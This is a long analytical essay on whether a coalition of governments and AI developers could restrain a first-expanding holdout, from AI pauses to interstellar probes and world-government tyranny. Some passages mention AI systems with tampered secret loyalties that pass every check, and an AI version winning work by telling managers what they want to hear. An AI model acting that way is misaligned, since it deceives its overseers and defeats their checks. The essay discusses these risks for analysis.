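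The alternatives attributed to Kaplan would measure and supervise developers, so they too would need some authority to enforce them against a company that refused. In September, Altman said that OpenAI most clearly needed governments' help with international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He thought companies should do what they could in the meantime. Leading American developers have agreed with the White House to establish safety standards, which Altman sees as an opening for shared limits. But The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to Pachocki's ceiling when he proposed it.

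A published ceiling could help a holdout plan. If the leaders all stopped at a log-perplexity of 0.70, a holdout would know how far it had to go to pass them, and that they had promised not to respond by going further. Altman and Brockman's limits could rise, but only when safeguards improved. Conditional restraint would require another rule letting the signatories pass the ceiling if an outsider did, and they would then take the risks the ceiling was supposed to prevent.

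### How long would a pause among the leaders last?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how closely outsiders follow the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with the best proprietary models available to the public. For each open-weight model, it identifies when a proprietary model first matched its score on a common index.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If every proprietary developer had paused that day and Kimi's makers had kept improving at the leaders' previous pace, they would have caught up in about three months. Anthropic recently decided to delay training its next model by six weeks, which would use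 up nearly half of that time.

Other estimates put the leaders further ahead. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month gap, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to general ability, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen.

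Companies also keep stronger models to themselves. Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier in private, so a holdout would have further to go to pass the real frontier. The holdout might also advance more slowly during a pause, since it would have no new models to copy. The table shows how much these effects could matter if the private lead were three months, an invented figure, and outsiders progressed at half the leaders' earlier speed.

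| Estimate of the public gap | Outsiders progress as fast as the leaders did | Outsiders progress half as fast | Half as fast, with a three-month private lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 93 days | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Mozilla, 4.4 months | 4.4 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Private tests, 8 to 10 months | 8 to 10 months | 16 to 20 months | 22 to 26 months |

If only the leading companies paused, somebody else would therefore probably overtake them in three months to two years. The lower figures could be too high if outsiders are already improving faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months even without a pause. But the estimate is based on a short and unsettled period, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

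Matching a model's score is also easier than running the model at the scale a holdout would need. An earlier version of Kimi, K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's example setup for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored have only 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little to hold the model in that form. Smaller models would fit easily. A treaty couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded, but it could make the most capable ones hard to use without a monitored data centre.

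The two leading open-weight models come from China and the United States, so an agreement between those two governments could cover both developers, the nearest followers in Raschka's figures. The pause would then last until a developer in a third country caught up, which Scher and colleagues expect to take a couple of years. An agreement among American companies alone would leave Kimi's developer, only three months behind, free to continue.

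## Must coordination be in place before expansion begins?

A pause of a year or two among AI developers is most useful if governments spend it agreeing on something that would be harder to agree on later. Many agreements can wait, because a strong coalition could still impose them years afterwards. But the first-expander argument suggests three deadlines: very fast growth on Earth, self-sustaining industry in space, and the first departure for another star. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes roughly the same stages and treats it as a failure if the contest ever reaches the last one.

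### Before fast growth on Earth

Until growth takes off, nobody knows who will win, so everyone has a reason to share. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a guaranteed 80 percent of an enormous prize as much more attractive than an 80 percent chance of getting all of it. This motive weakens once a leader emerges. Suppose two rivals value resources by the square root of their amount, so that a quarter of everything is worth half as much as everything. If their chances of winning are even, each will accept any guaranteed share above 25 percent. Once one rival's chance reaches 95 percent, it will insist on at least 90 percent, so they can still make a deal, but the other rival will get at most 10 percent.

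Forethought expects most leaders to want to slow an economy that doubled every six months, because such growth could make them lose power. The United States could, for example, pledge to cap the generating capacity it adds each year, and China could match the pledge after seeing the United States keep it. Limits on software would be much harder to enforce, and better software alone might bring massive gains in AI capabilities.

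A coalition that missed this deadline could still close a holdout's factories if it had kept enough of an advantage. But it couldn't erase what the holdout had learned, and a nuclear deterrent built during the boom might keep the coalition from closing the factories.

### Before self-sustaining industry in space

An asteroid mine that needs chips and spare parts from Earth is vulnerable to an embargo. Once industry in space can make everything it needs, the coalition has to match it or use force. Head starts within the solar system can also grow quickly, as the earlier calculations showed.

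According to Forethought, an agreement to leave unclaimed space resources alone would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by about nine orders of magnitude. Its suggestions include limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. The warning time this gives depends on the growth rates. If Earth's economy doubles every year and industry in space doubles every eight months, the space economy would take another 13 years to match Earth's. If industry in space doubles every month, it would take about seven months, which is too short for most treaty negotiations.

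Removing a holdout's collectors would still be physically possible, since a signal can cross the inner solar system in well under an hour and weapons could follow within months or years. But the coalition would have to be stronger than the builder. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a builder with about five times its rival's energy might be able to destroy the rival's equipment with lasers or missiles. If the builder had that advantage, trying to undo the expansion could start a war that the coalition would lose.

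### Before the first departure

Suppose a holdout launches a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light, and the coalition sends a pursuer at 99.9 percent a year later. The probe is 0.99 light-years ahead and the pursuer gains 0.009 light-years each year, so the time it needs to catch up is

0.99 / (0.999 − 0.99) = 110 years

The pursuer catches up with the probe about 110 light-years from Earth. More than 10,000 stars are closer than that, and the probe would reach any of them first. At a star 50 light-years away, the pursuer would arrive six and a half months after the probe. That delay might not matter if the probe's machines doubled yearly, but if they doubled monthly, they would already have multiplied about 90-fold. If both travel at the same speed, the pursuer never catches the probe in flight.

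Even a radio message telling the probe to turn back would take 99 years to reach it. In *Space governance*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed craft to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, but a holdout could leave out the receiver.

Going faster also makes collisions with interstellar dust more dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the energy of a collision rises with the time dilation factor, the amount by which a moving clock slows down. This factor is about 7 for the probe and 22 for its pursuer, so each grain of dust would hit the pursuer with about three times as much energy.

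The table shows how much the probe's speed matters if a pursuer leaves a year later at 99.9 percent of light speed. The energy figures assume perfect efficiency and leave out fuel for braking.

| Speed of the holdout's probe | Energy to launch one tonne, in today's world energy use | Time for the pursuer to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of light speed | 6.5 hours | 6 weeks |
| 50 percent | 8 days | 1 year |
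| 90 percent | 10 weeks | 9 years |
| 99 percent | 11 months | 110 years |
| 99.9 percent | 3 years | Never |

A holdout with 1 percent of today's energy supply would need about 90 years to launch one tonne at 99 percent of light speed. With a thousand times as much energy, it would need about a month. A holdout without a huge energy supply can therefore launch only slow or very small probes, and a coalition with faster craft could overtake the slow ones. This means that meeting the first two deadlines makes the third much easier to meet.

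If a holdout launched many fast probes, nobody could realistically recall them. 80,000 Hours thinks a short burst of launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. If every settlement then launched two more probes, after ten steps there would be 1,024 probes to chase for each one in the original burst.

### Why distance weakens enforcement

Suppose a settlement 25 light-years away breaks the coalition's rules. The news takes 25 years to reach Earth, and an order to stop takes another 25 to get back. By then, a factory that doubles every year could have doubled 50 times.

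Sending an army would be slower still. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson argues that a civilisation can expand at half the speed of light because its seeds are tiny and grow from whatever they find on arrival. Weapons and fuel don't multiply on the way, and moving them faster than about 2 percent of light speed may use an absurd amount of energy unless the sender can recover what was spent accelerating them. The side with more military resources nearby would therefore tend to win.

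The coalition could get around this by sending seeds that grow into a garrison. But a reader of Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* asks why a governor and troops with no relief expected for generations should obey a distant authority. If the garrison became disloyal, the coalition could only send another garrison against it.

Supervision eventually becomes impossible even in principle. Ord calculates that, because space is expanding, light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. A signal can make the round trip only within half that radius, which contains an eighth of the volume. In the other seven-eighths, the coalition could send an order but never learn whether anyone had obeyed it.

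### Building loyalty in

Bostrom regards this as a technical problem at root. His solution is for a singleton to give all its colonisers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of those laws would require them to give the same desire to any descendants. It would also require them to check new copies more strictly as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero. The singleton could delay wide colonisation until it had the technology to make this reliable.

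The checks have to reduce each copy's chance of losing the commitment faster than the colonists multiply, so a chance that merely approaches zero isn't enough. Suppose each settlement founds two more and the first copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of losing the commitment. If that chance halves in each generation while the number of copies doubles, the expected number of failures is the same in every generation and the total keeps rising. If the chance instead falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, the expected number of failures over all generations is only four in a million.

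For copying errors, this looks achievable. Ord estimates that the reachable region contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. If the colonisers made 10^22 copies and every one started with an error, four checks that failed independently and each missed one error in a million would still have about a 99 percent chance of catching them all.

Learning is a harder test, because a settlement near an unfamiliar star must change to be useful. To guard against unwanted changes in a mind's values, Bostrom proposes a "safety pact", in which someone authorises a trusted overseer to reverse any change that person would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself. Assadi similarly notes that people might reset AI systems to an earlier state if the systems' goals drifted. A settlement could keep unaltered copies of its founders to review major changes. But after a million years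 the copies might not understand the changes, and if they learned enough to understand them, their own values could drift too. Two settlements could also stay loyal to the same law but disagree about what it required.

Even perfect copying would not protect against sabotage of the original design. Forethought summarises work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution but really serve whoever tampered with them. If someone corrupted the colonisers' original design in this way, the copies would inherit the corruption and still pass every check that they matched the original.

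The coalition could use designs from several separate teams, much as Forethought recommends getting military AI from more than one provider. If each of five designs had an independent 5 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance of all five being corrupt would be about one in three million. But the chance of at least one being corrupt would be 23 percent, up from 5 percent with a single design, so using several designs helps only if the loyal colonists can contain the corrupt ones.

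Built-in loyalty also doesn't constrain probes that others build. Bostrom's singleton has no external rivals when its colonisers leave, but a coalition with rivals would first have to be able to stop every launch it hadn't approved.

### Forbidding departure altogether

Hanson doubts that colonisation under central control would work. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he predicts that people will create a strong world government to manage economic competition, overpopulation and drifting values. Independent colonies could change its policies locally, outcompete industries at home and lower the status of the central authorities, so those authorities would want to control them. But distant settlers couldn't take part in decisions as equals without slowing everything down, and a single group that broke away and kept expanding could undo the success of controlling all the others. More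 colonies, longer distances and better technology would make such a breakaway more likely.

A government that valued its rules might therefore ban interstellar colonisation entirely. Hanson expects would-be colonists to resist the ban and try to evade it, some perhaps because they want freedom from the government. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he wants them to succeed because he thinks a single world culture is becoming less adaptive and a galaxy of varied cultures could restart healthy cultural evolution. He acknowledges that Earth might soon have to defend itself against the colonists' strange and powerful descendants.

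Hanson considers it "crazy hard" to constrain expeditions permanently, and thinks a stable world government that blocks departure is the most likely long-run obstacle to settling the galaxy. A reader objects that the ban would have to hold for as long as Earth could produce new attempts, which Hanson puts at half a billion years. For a government to have even a 50 percent chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of collapse could be no more than about 1.4 in a billion. A thousand-year ban would have a 90 percent chance of lasting even if the yearly risk were about one in 9,500.

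The ban Bostrom needs is temporary, to give people time to make colonisers reliable. It is also easier to enforce than rules in distant colonies, because every launch starts in one solar system. Hanson's objection becomes serious if people never solve the loyalty problem, or if the government refuses to admit they have solved it because it wants to keep its monopoly.

### When two civilisations meet

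Coordination on a civilisation's home planet might not end the competition. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the same problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. He sets it aside to limit his paper's scope, but says it is still important.

Hanson estimates in *Our Future* that expanding civilisations arise about once per million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly a billion years. The region that Earth can still affect has about 20 billion galaxies, so it might produce 20,000 such civilisations. These estimates depend heavily on a model that Hanson and his colleagues use to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. 80,000 Hours thinks intelligent life is exceptionally rare and sees little need to prepare for an encounter.

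If Hanson is right, conditional restraint would be a poor defence. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that started a billion light-years away and spread at 99 percent of light speed would reach the coalition 10 million years after the first light from its expansion did. The coalition would have plenty of time to arm itself, but in that time it could reach only galaxies within about 10 million light-years. Fear of such a meeting might lead civilisations to tax their own regions and send huge forces to the border long before they knew anything about their neighbours. Hanson worries that this could waste much of what they own.

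### What waiting would cost

If nobody else is expanding, waiting costs surprisingly little. The radius of the region that Earth can still affect shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

3 × 1 / 16.5 billion

or roughly one part in 5 billion. Ord translates this into about three galaxies a year and gives the losses from longer delays.

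| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02 percent |
| 10 million years | 0.2 percent |
| 100 million years | 2 percent |
| 1 billion years | 20 percent |
| 10 billion years | 80 percent |

The proportions hardly change for craft travelling at 2 to 100 percent of light speed. In about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way, would still be within reach. Ord assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it doesn't, these limits may not apply.

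By this measure, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes success even one part in 5 billion more likely. Spending a thousand years making colonisers reliable would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by about 0.00002 percent.

Humanity could lose much more from the danger of staying in one place. If the risk of extinction were one in 10,000 each year, the total risk over a thousand-year wait would be about 9.5 percent, nearly half a million times the loss from receding galaxies. Self-sustaining settlements elsewhere in the solar system might reduce that risk without sending anyone to the stars. But they would need the kind of industry covered by the second deadline, so the coalition would have to agree on rules for that industry before building them.

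Ord's figures also describe a delay that everyone shares, in which humanity as a whole loses little. If the coalition waits and a holdout leaves, the coalition could lose nearly everything beyond its own neighbourhood, even if it planned to copy Shulman's strategy of expanding first and consuming later. This difference is a strong reason to agree on a delay before anyone is able to leave.

### Would early rules last?

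Writing rules for settling space decades in advance could be worthwhile if the rules lasted until they were needed. As an example of lasting rules, 80,000 Hours cites the United States Constitution, which has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. It also suggests that governments may agree more easily about distant stars than about asteroid mining, because they care little about gains so far in the future and can be generous with them. Forethought proposes that new space laws or treaties include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, and thinks this might meet little opposition today.

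Governments could also forget an early agreement, reinterpret it or withdraw from it. If an agreement has an 80 percent chance of surviving each decade, it has a 33 percent chance of lasting 50 years and an 11 percent chance of lasting a century. Advanced AI may well arrive before anyone can settle widely beyond Earth, and it could transform the governments that signed. 80,000 Hours adds that early rules might do harm if they last, because people may later have much better ideas about how to govern space.

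Forethought suggests guarding against premature rules by making them expire unless governments renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later and took four years. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

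An expiry date suits rules for dividing up resources better than it suits a ban on departure. If renewing the ban required everyone's consent, one member that wanted to leave could end it by refusing, and a holdout would know when to have its probes ready. It would be safer to keep the ban in force until members agreed on a replacement, with mandatory regular reviews. This would favour members who never wanted anyone to leave, but given Ord's figures, even a few thousand years of deadlock would put very few galaxies out of reach.

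## Can the coalition stay restrained inside, and at what cost?

A ban on departure can last thousands of years only if the coalition still wants to enforce it at the end. Even if the coalition's limits bind every actor on Earth, some provinces, agencies, companies and AI systems gain influence faster than others, and in time the faster ones could be running the coalition.

The coalition doesn't have to grow for this to happen. Suppose a world government keeps its total budget constant, and one agency with 1 percent of the money gains on the others by 1 percent a year because it argues for funds slightly better. It would have half the budget after about 460 years. The process could be much faster among AI systems. If managers reassign the government's work every month, and one version of an AI gains 10 percent a month on its rivals, it would go from 1 percent of the work to half in about four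 years. It might gain because it does better work, or only because it is better at telling managers what they want to hear.

A coalition's population can also shift toward the groups that reproduce fastest. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect opposed to birth control, whose women averaged nine children according to a 1953 study. If such a group started as 1 percent of a population in which everyone else had two children, and all its children stayed, it would be a majority in a little over three generations. Bostrom thinks uploads could multiply far faster, doubling their numbers in days or less, so a government that guaranteed every copy an income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt. A coalition that included uploads would have to limit copying as well as factories.

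### Changing what pays

Bostrom would mainly use taxes and subsidies to protect the slower types. He considers a general ban on the faster types crude and wasteful, because they may do useful work very efficiently. A government might still ban the creation of the most dangerous types, such as agents with psychopathic tendencies, and it could also restrict what some types may own.

The size of the tax depends on how much faster the fast type grows. Say it has a share p of all resources and grows at a rate h, while everyone else grows at a lower rate g. The government takes a fraction τ of the fast type's gains and pays it to everyone else. Both sides then grow equally fast if

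h(1 − τ) = g + τhp / (1 − p)

which gives

τ = (1 − p)(h − g) / h

At the 5 and 2 percent growth rates of the hundred-actor example, a fast type with 1 percent of the economy would have to pay a tax of about 59 percent. If the government waited until the fast type owned half of the economy, a 30 percent tax would be enough, because each taxpayer would have fewer others to support, but by then the fast type might have the votes to block it.

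The tax can be useful even if it works imperfectly. If the fast type always hid a tenth of its gains, it would still reach half the economy, but in nearly 1,600 years instead of 160. The formula assumes that the tax office stays honest throughout, although the fast type would have more money every year to corrupt it.

### Could a majority keep splitting?

Taxes can't hold a coalition together if most of its members decide to leave the rest behind. In the Forethought example, 51 of a hundred equal actors outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 leave the other 25 behind. If this continued, the winning blocs would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2 members.

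Davidson suggests four reasons why the first bloc might form anyway. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, and expect that no smaller group among them would find an equally motivating ideology that excluded the rest. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could stop any part from breaking away. He finds the arguments from ideology and government especially compelling.

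A restrained coalition needs its members to stay together as well as join. Willingness to take risks doesn't keep them together, since a member who gambled once may gamble again. Shared ideology is less reliable than Davidson suggests. The Soviet Union and China were both communist, yet their troops fought on the border in 1969. Binding promises would work if rivals could trust the machines that enforced them, but nobody has yet shown that they could. A government is the most convincing of the four because it can act against a breakaway group without waiting for other countries to agree. But members would then have a strong reason to compete for control of it.

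Davidson's list leaves out a practical obstacle to repeated splitting, which is that the 25 members the 26 want to drop could trade with the 49 already dropped. For the 26 to have more than half of world output, the output of those 49 must first fall below 1/51 of the 51-member bloc's. In Davidson's growth formula, this happens only after the bloc has grown about 1,200-fold. The 26 would then have to grow roughly another 600-fold before 14 of them could break away. Energy use on Earth can probably rise only 1,000- to 10,000-fold, so there is room for one such split, and further ones would have to wait for industry in space. A bloc that began with a larger majority could finish splitting sooner.

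### How insect colonies police themselves

Insect colonies have dealt with a version of the internal problem for millions of years. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker that lays eggs does less of the colony's work, and if every worker laid eggs, the colony would die.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay if nobody stopped them. In a large colony with one queen, natural selection would settle on a proportion of

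(1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the relatedness among workers. For full sisters, r is 0.75 and the proportion is 14 percent. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so r is only about 0.3 and the predicted proportion is 54 percent. In real honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays. The main reason is that other workers find and kill the eggs.

*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared this policing in nine wasp species and the honeybee. The policing's effectiveness is how much less likely a worker's egg is to survive than a queen's, so at 98.4 percent, a worker's egg has 1.6 percent of the chance of a queen's egg. The table shows five of the ten species.

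| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries | The same in colonies without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 41.4 percent | 32 percent | 26 percent |
| Saxon wasp | 87.5 percent | 11.9 percent | 12.1 percent |
| European hornet | 98.0 percent | 2.8 percent | 11.6 percent |
| Common wasp | 100 percent | 1.0 percent | 29.7 percent |
| Honeybee | 98.4 percent | 0.07 percent | 36.4 percent |

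Across all ten species, fewer workers tried to lay eggs where policing was more effective. The correlation was −0.94 after Wenseleers and Ratnieks put effectiveness on a logarithmic scale, and the relationship held when they allowed for common ancestry. Ten species is a small sample, but colonies that lose their queen provide another test, because policing stops. The proportion of honeybee workers with active ovaries then rises about 500-fold. The loss of policing may not explain the whole increase, since a colony without a queen is dying and its workers have a last chance to leave offspring.

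In insect colonies with a queen, more workers reproduced in species where the workers were more closely related, so shared interests alone did not produce the most restraint. The usual explanation is that a worker with many half-sisters has more reason to police them by destroying their eggs. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, point out that biologists have paid less attention to another possible reason for policing, the harm to the colony when workers reproduce. A later analysis of more than 100 species supported the relatedness explanation but left much of the variation unexplained. If something similar holds for people, a coalition united by ideology might police itself less carefully than one whose members distrust each other.

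Workers also find ways around the police. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs in other colonies, and the workers there leave the eggs alone, possibly because they smell like a queen's. Some Asian honeybee workers lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that polices them. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in some species the workers that police others also lay eggs themselves. A coalition's inspectors could likewise use their position to gain an advantage.

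### Cancer

An animal's body has to restrain its own cells. A cancer begins when a line of cells escapes the normal limits on growth and multiplies, harming the body. Cells can repair damaged DNA, and badly damaged ones usually stop dividing or kill themselves. The immune system destroys some of those that keep dividing. A cell line generally has to get past several of these safeguards before it becomes dangerous.

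In a very simple model, a body has N cells and k independent safeguards, each of which fails in a fraction u of the cells. The expected number of cancers is

N × u^k

A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells. If each safeguard against cancer failed in one cell in a thousand, five safeguards would leave an average of 0.03 cancers per person. A roughly elephant-sized animal, with 60 times as many cells, would average 1.8 cancers with the same five safeguards but only 0.0018 with a sixth. A little extra protection can therefore offset a large increase in size. Elephants don't appear to get more cancer than people do. This may be partly because they have about 20 copies of the gene TP53, while people have one. TP53 makes damaged cells stop dividing or die.

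The expected number never reaches zero, and about one person in five develops cancer in their lifetime. The model also underestimates the risk, because a cell that has lost one safeguard may multiply and give its descendants more chances to lose the next. Similarly, a government agency that escaped its spending limit could use the extra money to weaken its auditors.

A tumour usually dies with the body because it can't leave, though Tasmanian devils pass on a facial cancer by biting each other. A breakaway group with spacecraft could also leave, and so outlive the coalition. Bodies evolved their safeguards against cancer through competition, because animals with poor safeguards left fewer descendants. A coalition that covered the whole world would have no competitors, so it would have to find the faults in its own safeguards before they became fatal.

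### A government with no outside

Without competitors, the coalition might also treat people differently. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton might reduce some risks but increase the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

The economist Bryan Caplan examines this danger in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) by asking why the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders replaced them. Economic failure doesn't explain the change, because both regimes were very secure while millions of their people starved. Caplan thinks later leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but it would then fall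 behind and eventually become easy to overthrow.

A global totalitarian state wouldn't have this dilemma. Its leaders would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It would still need loyal successors, but Caplan expects that technology could help. Brain scans might identify secret doubters in the ruling party, and life extension might keep one leader in power indefinitely. Assadi lists life extension and AI systems that never age among the technologies that might let humanity choose its future, because they could stop values from changing between generations, but they would preserve a tyrant's values just as well.

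Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He admits this involves a lot of guesswork, and wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. His practical concern is that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become the reason for creating a world government. The first-expander argument could easily become such a reason, because it can justify stopping an actor that is still tiny and has harmed nobody.

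The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't escape by moving abroad. A holdout might therefore be the only refuge from a bad coalition, even though it could outgrow a good one. Caplan makes a related point about a world divided among a few totalitarian states, where having more independent countries makes it more likely that one will liberalise and make the others look bad. A split could therefore end a coalition's tyranny, though it would also end the coalition's restraint.

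### Would it decay?

In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks whether a world government would deteriorate with age. Older companies tend to grow more slowly, large software systems become so tangled that programmers eventually replace them, and empires rise and fall. Other systems, such as industries with many competing firms, keep renewing themselves. Hanson leaves open which kind a world government would resemble, but a body whose purpose is to limit competition seems unlike a competitive industry.

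Historical evidence gives this idea some support. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose during its first 200 years and then levelled off, so that some states lasted for millennia. The study covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. But premodern states had neighbours who could conquer them once they weakened. A world government might become just as fragile and survive for much longer, because nobody outside could conquer it.

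Hanson has also argued, on Overcoming Bias, that even a harmful world government could preserve itself more easily, since it would have no outside threats. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he calls a competent world government with bad values the most worrying case. Decay would at least give people under a bad government a chance of escape. But if a good government decayed, it would lose control of competitive selection, perhaps at a time when a holdout could grow much faster than anyone can today.

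### Keeping the enforcer limited

A narrow mandate is one possible safeguard. Bostrom says a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disrupts its inhabitants' lives. It might control only rocket launches, advanced chips and self-expanding factories, and leave everything else to its members. Hanson wonders whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would also protect them from decay.

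But a force that can close any factory can also close a newspaper, so a mandate restrains it only if somebody else can enforce the mandate. A narrow mandate would also do little about selection inside the coalition. A government can tax some ways of life and subsidise others only if it knows how people live, and it can ban dangerous types of mind only if it inspects the minds people create. Controlling more of this internal selection therefore requires more power over the coalition's own members.

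The coalition could also divide control of its weapons. Suppose five separate bodies each hold a key. Each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to misuse the weapons, and a 10 percent chance of refusing to use them when a holdout has to be stopped. If these chances are independent, the number of keys required affects the risks of misuse and inaction as follows.

| Keys required | Chance that enough holders would misuse the weapons | Chance that too few would act against a holdout |
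|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 2 | 8 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 3 | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 4 | 0.05 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 | 0.001 percent | 41 percent |

Requiring three of the five keys makes both failures unlikely. But the holders wouldn't act independently if one party appointed all five, or if all five took advice from the same AI system. Any three who conspired could also use the weapons against the other two, which is Davidson's splintering problem on a smaller scale. Each additional key could also delay action while the holdout kept growing.

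Limited terms would ensure that leaders change, and Caplan's history suggests that totalitarian regimes are most likely to soften when they do. But frequent changes also give more people a chance to seize power. If each leader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making their own rule permanent, the chance of permanent rule over a thousand years would be 9.5 percent with ten-year terms and 2 percent with fifty-year terms. Short terms are therefore safer only if somebody can remove a leader who refuses to leave, which again requires divided control.

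### Comparing the dangers

Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He thinks preventing one may be very difficult, and that anyone who tries should consider whether they are increasing other risks, such as global tyranny. He suggests that promoting coordination among many governments may be more promising than promoting a world government.

The comparison can be made explicit. Let a be the amount by which a coalition reduces the probability of an evolutionary future, and H the harm such a future would do. Let b be the amount by which the coalition increases the probability of lasting tyranny, and T the harm of that. The coalition is worth having, on these two counts alone, if

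aH > bT

For example, a coalition might lower the chance of an evolutionary future from 20 to 15 percent and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 2 to 4 percent. It would do more good than harm unless tyranny was more than 2.5 times as bad as an evolutionary future. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

People who agreed on the probabilities could still disagree about the harms. H would be enormous if competition led to Bostrom's economy with nothing conscious in it, but might be small or even negative if fast-growing agents lived well and valued much of what people value. T depends heavily on how long a tyranny would last. If Hanson is right about decay, the descendants of its victims might recover their freedom, whereas an economy without consciousness would have nobody left to recover anything. A tyranny that caused intense suffering for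 a million years could still be worse than having no conscious beings.

Tyranny is also possible without a coalition. If the first-expander argument is right, the holdout ends up with nearly all resources, and probably with enough power to rule everyone else. Nobody would have given it a narrow mandate, divided its weapons among five key holders or limited its leaders' terms, so b could be small or even negative. But if defence is strong enough for many independent powers to survive unrestrained competition, a global enforcer could be the most likely source of a lasting tyranny.
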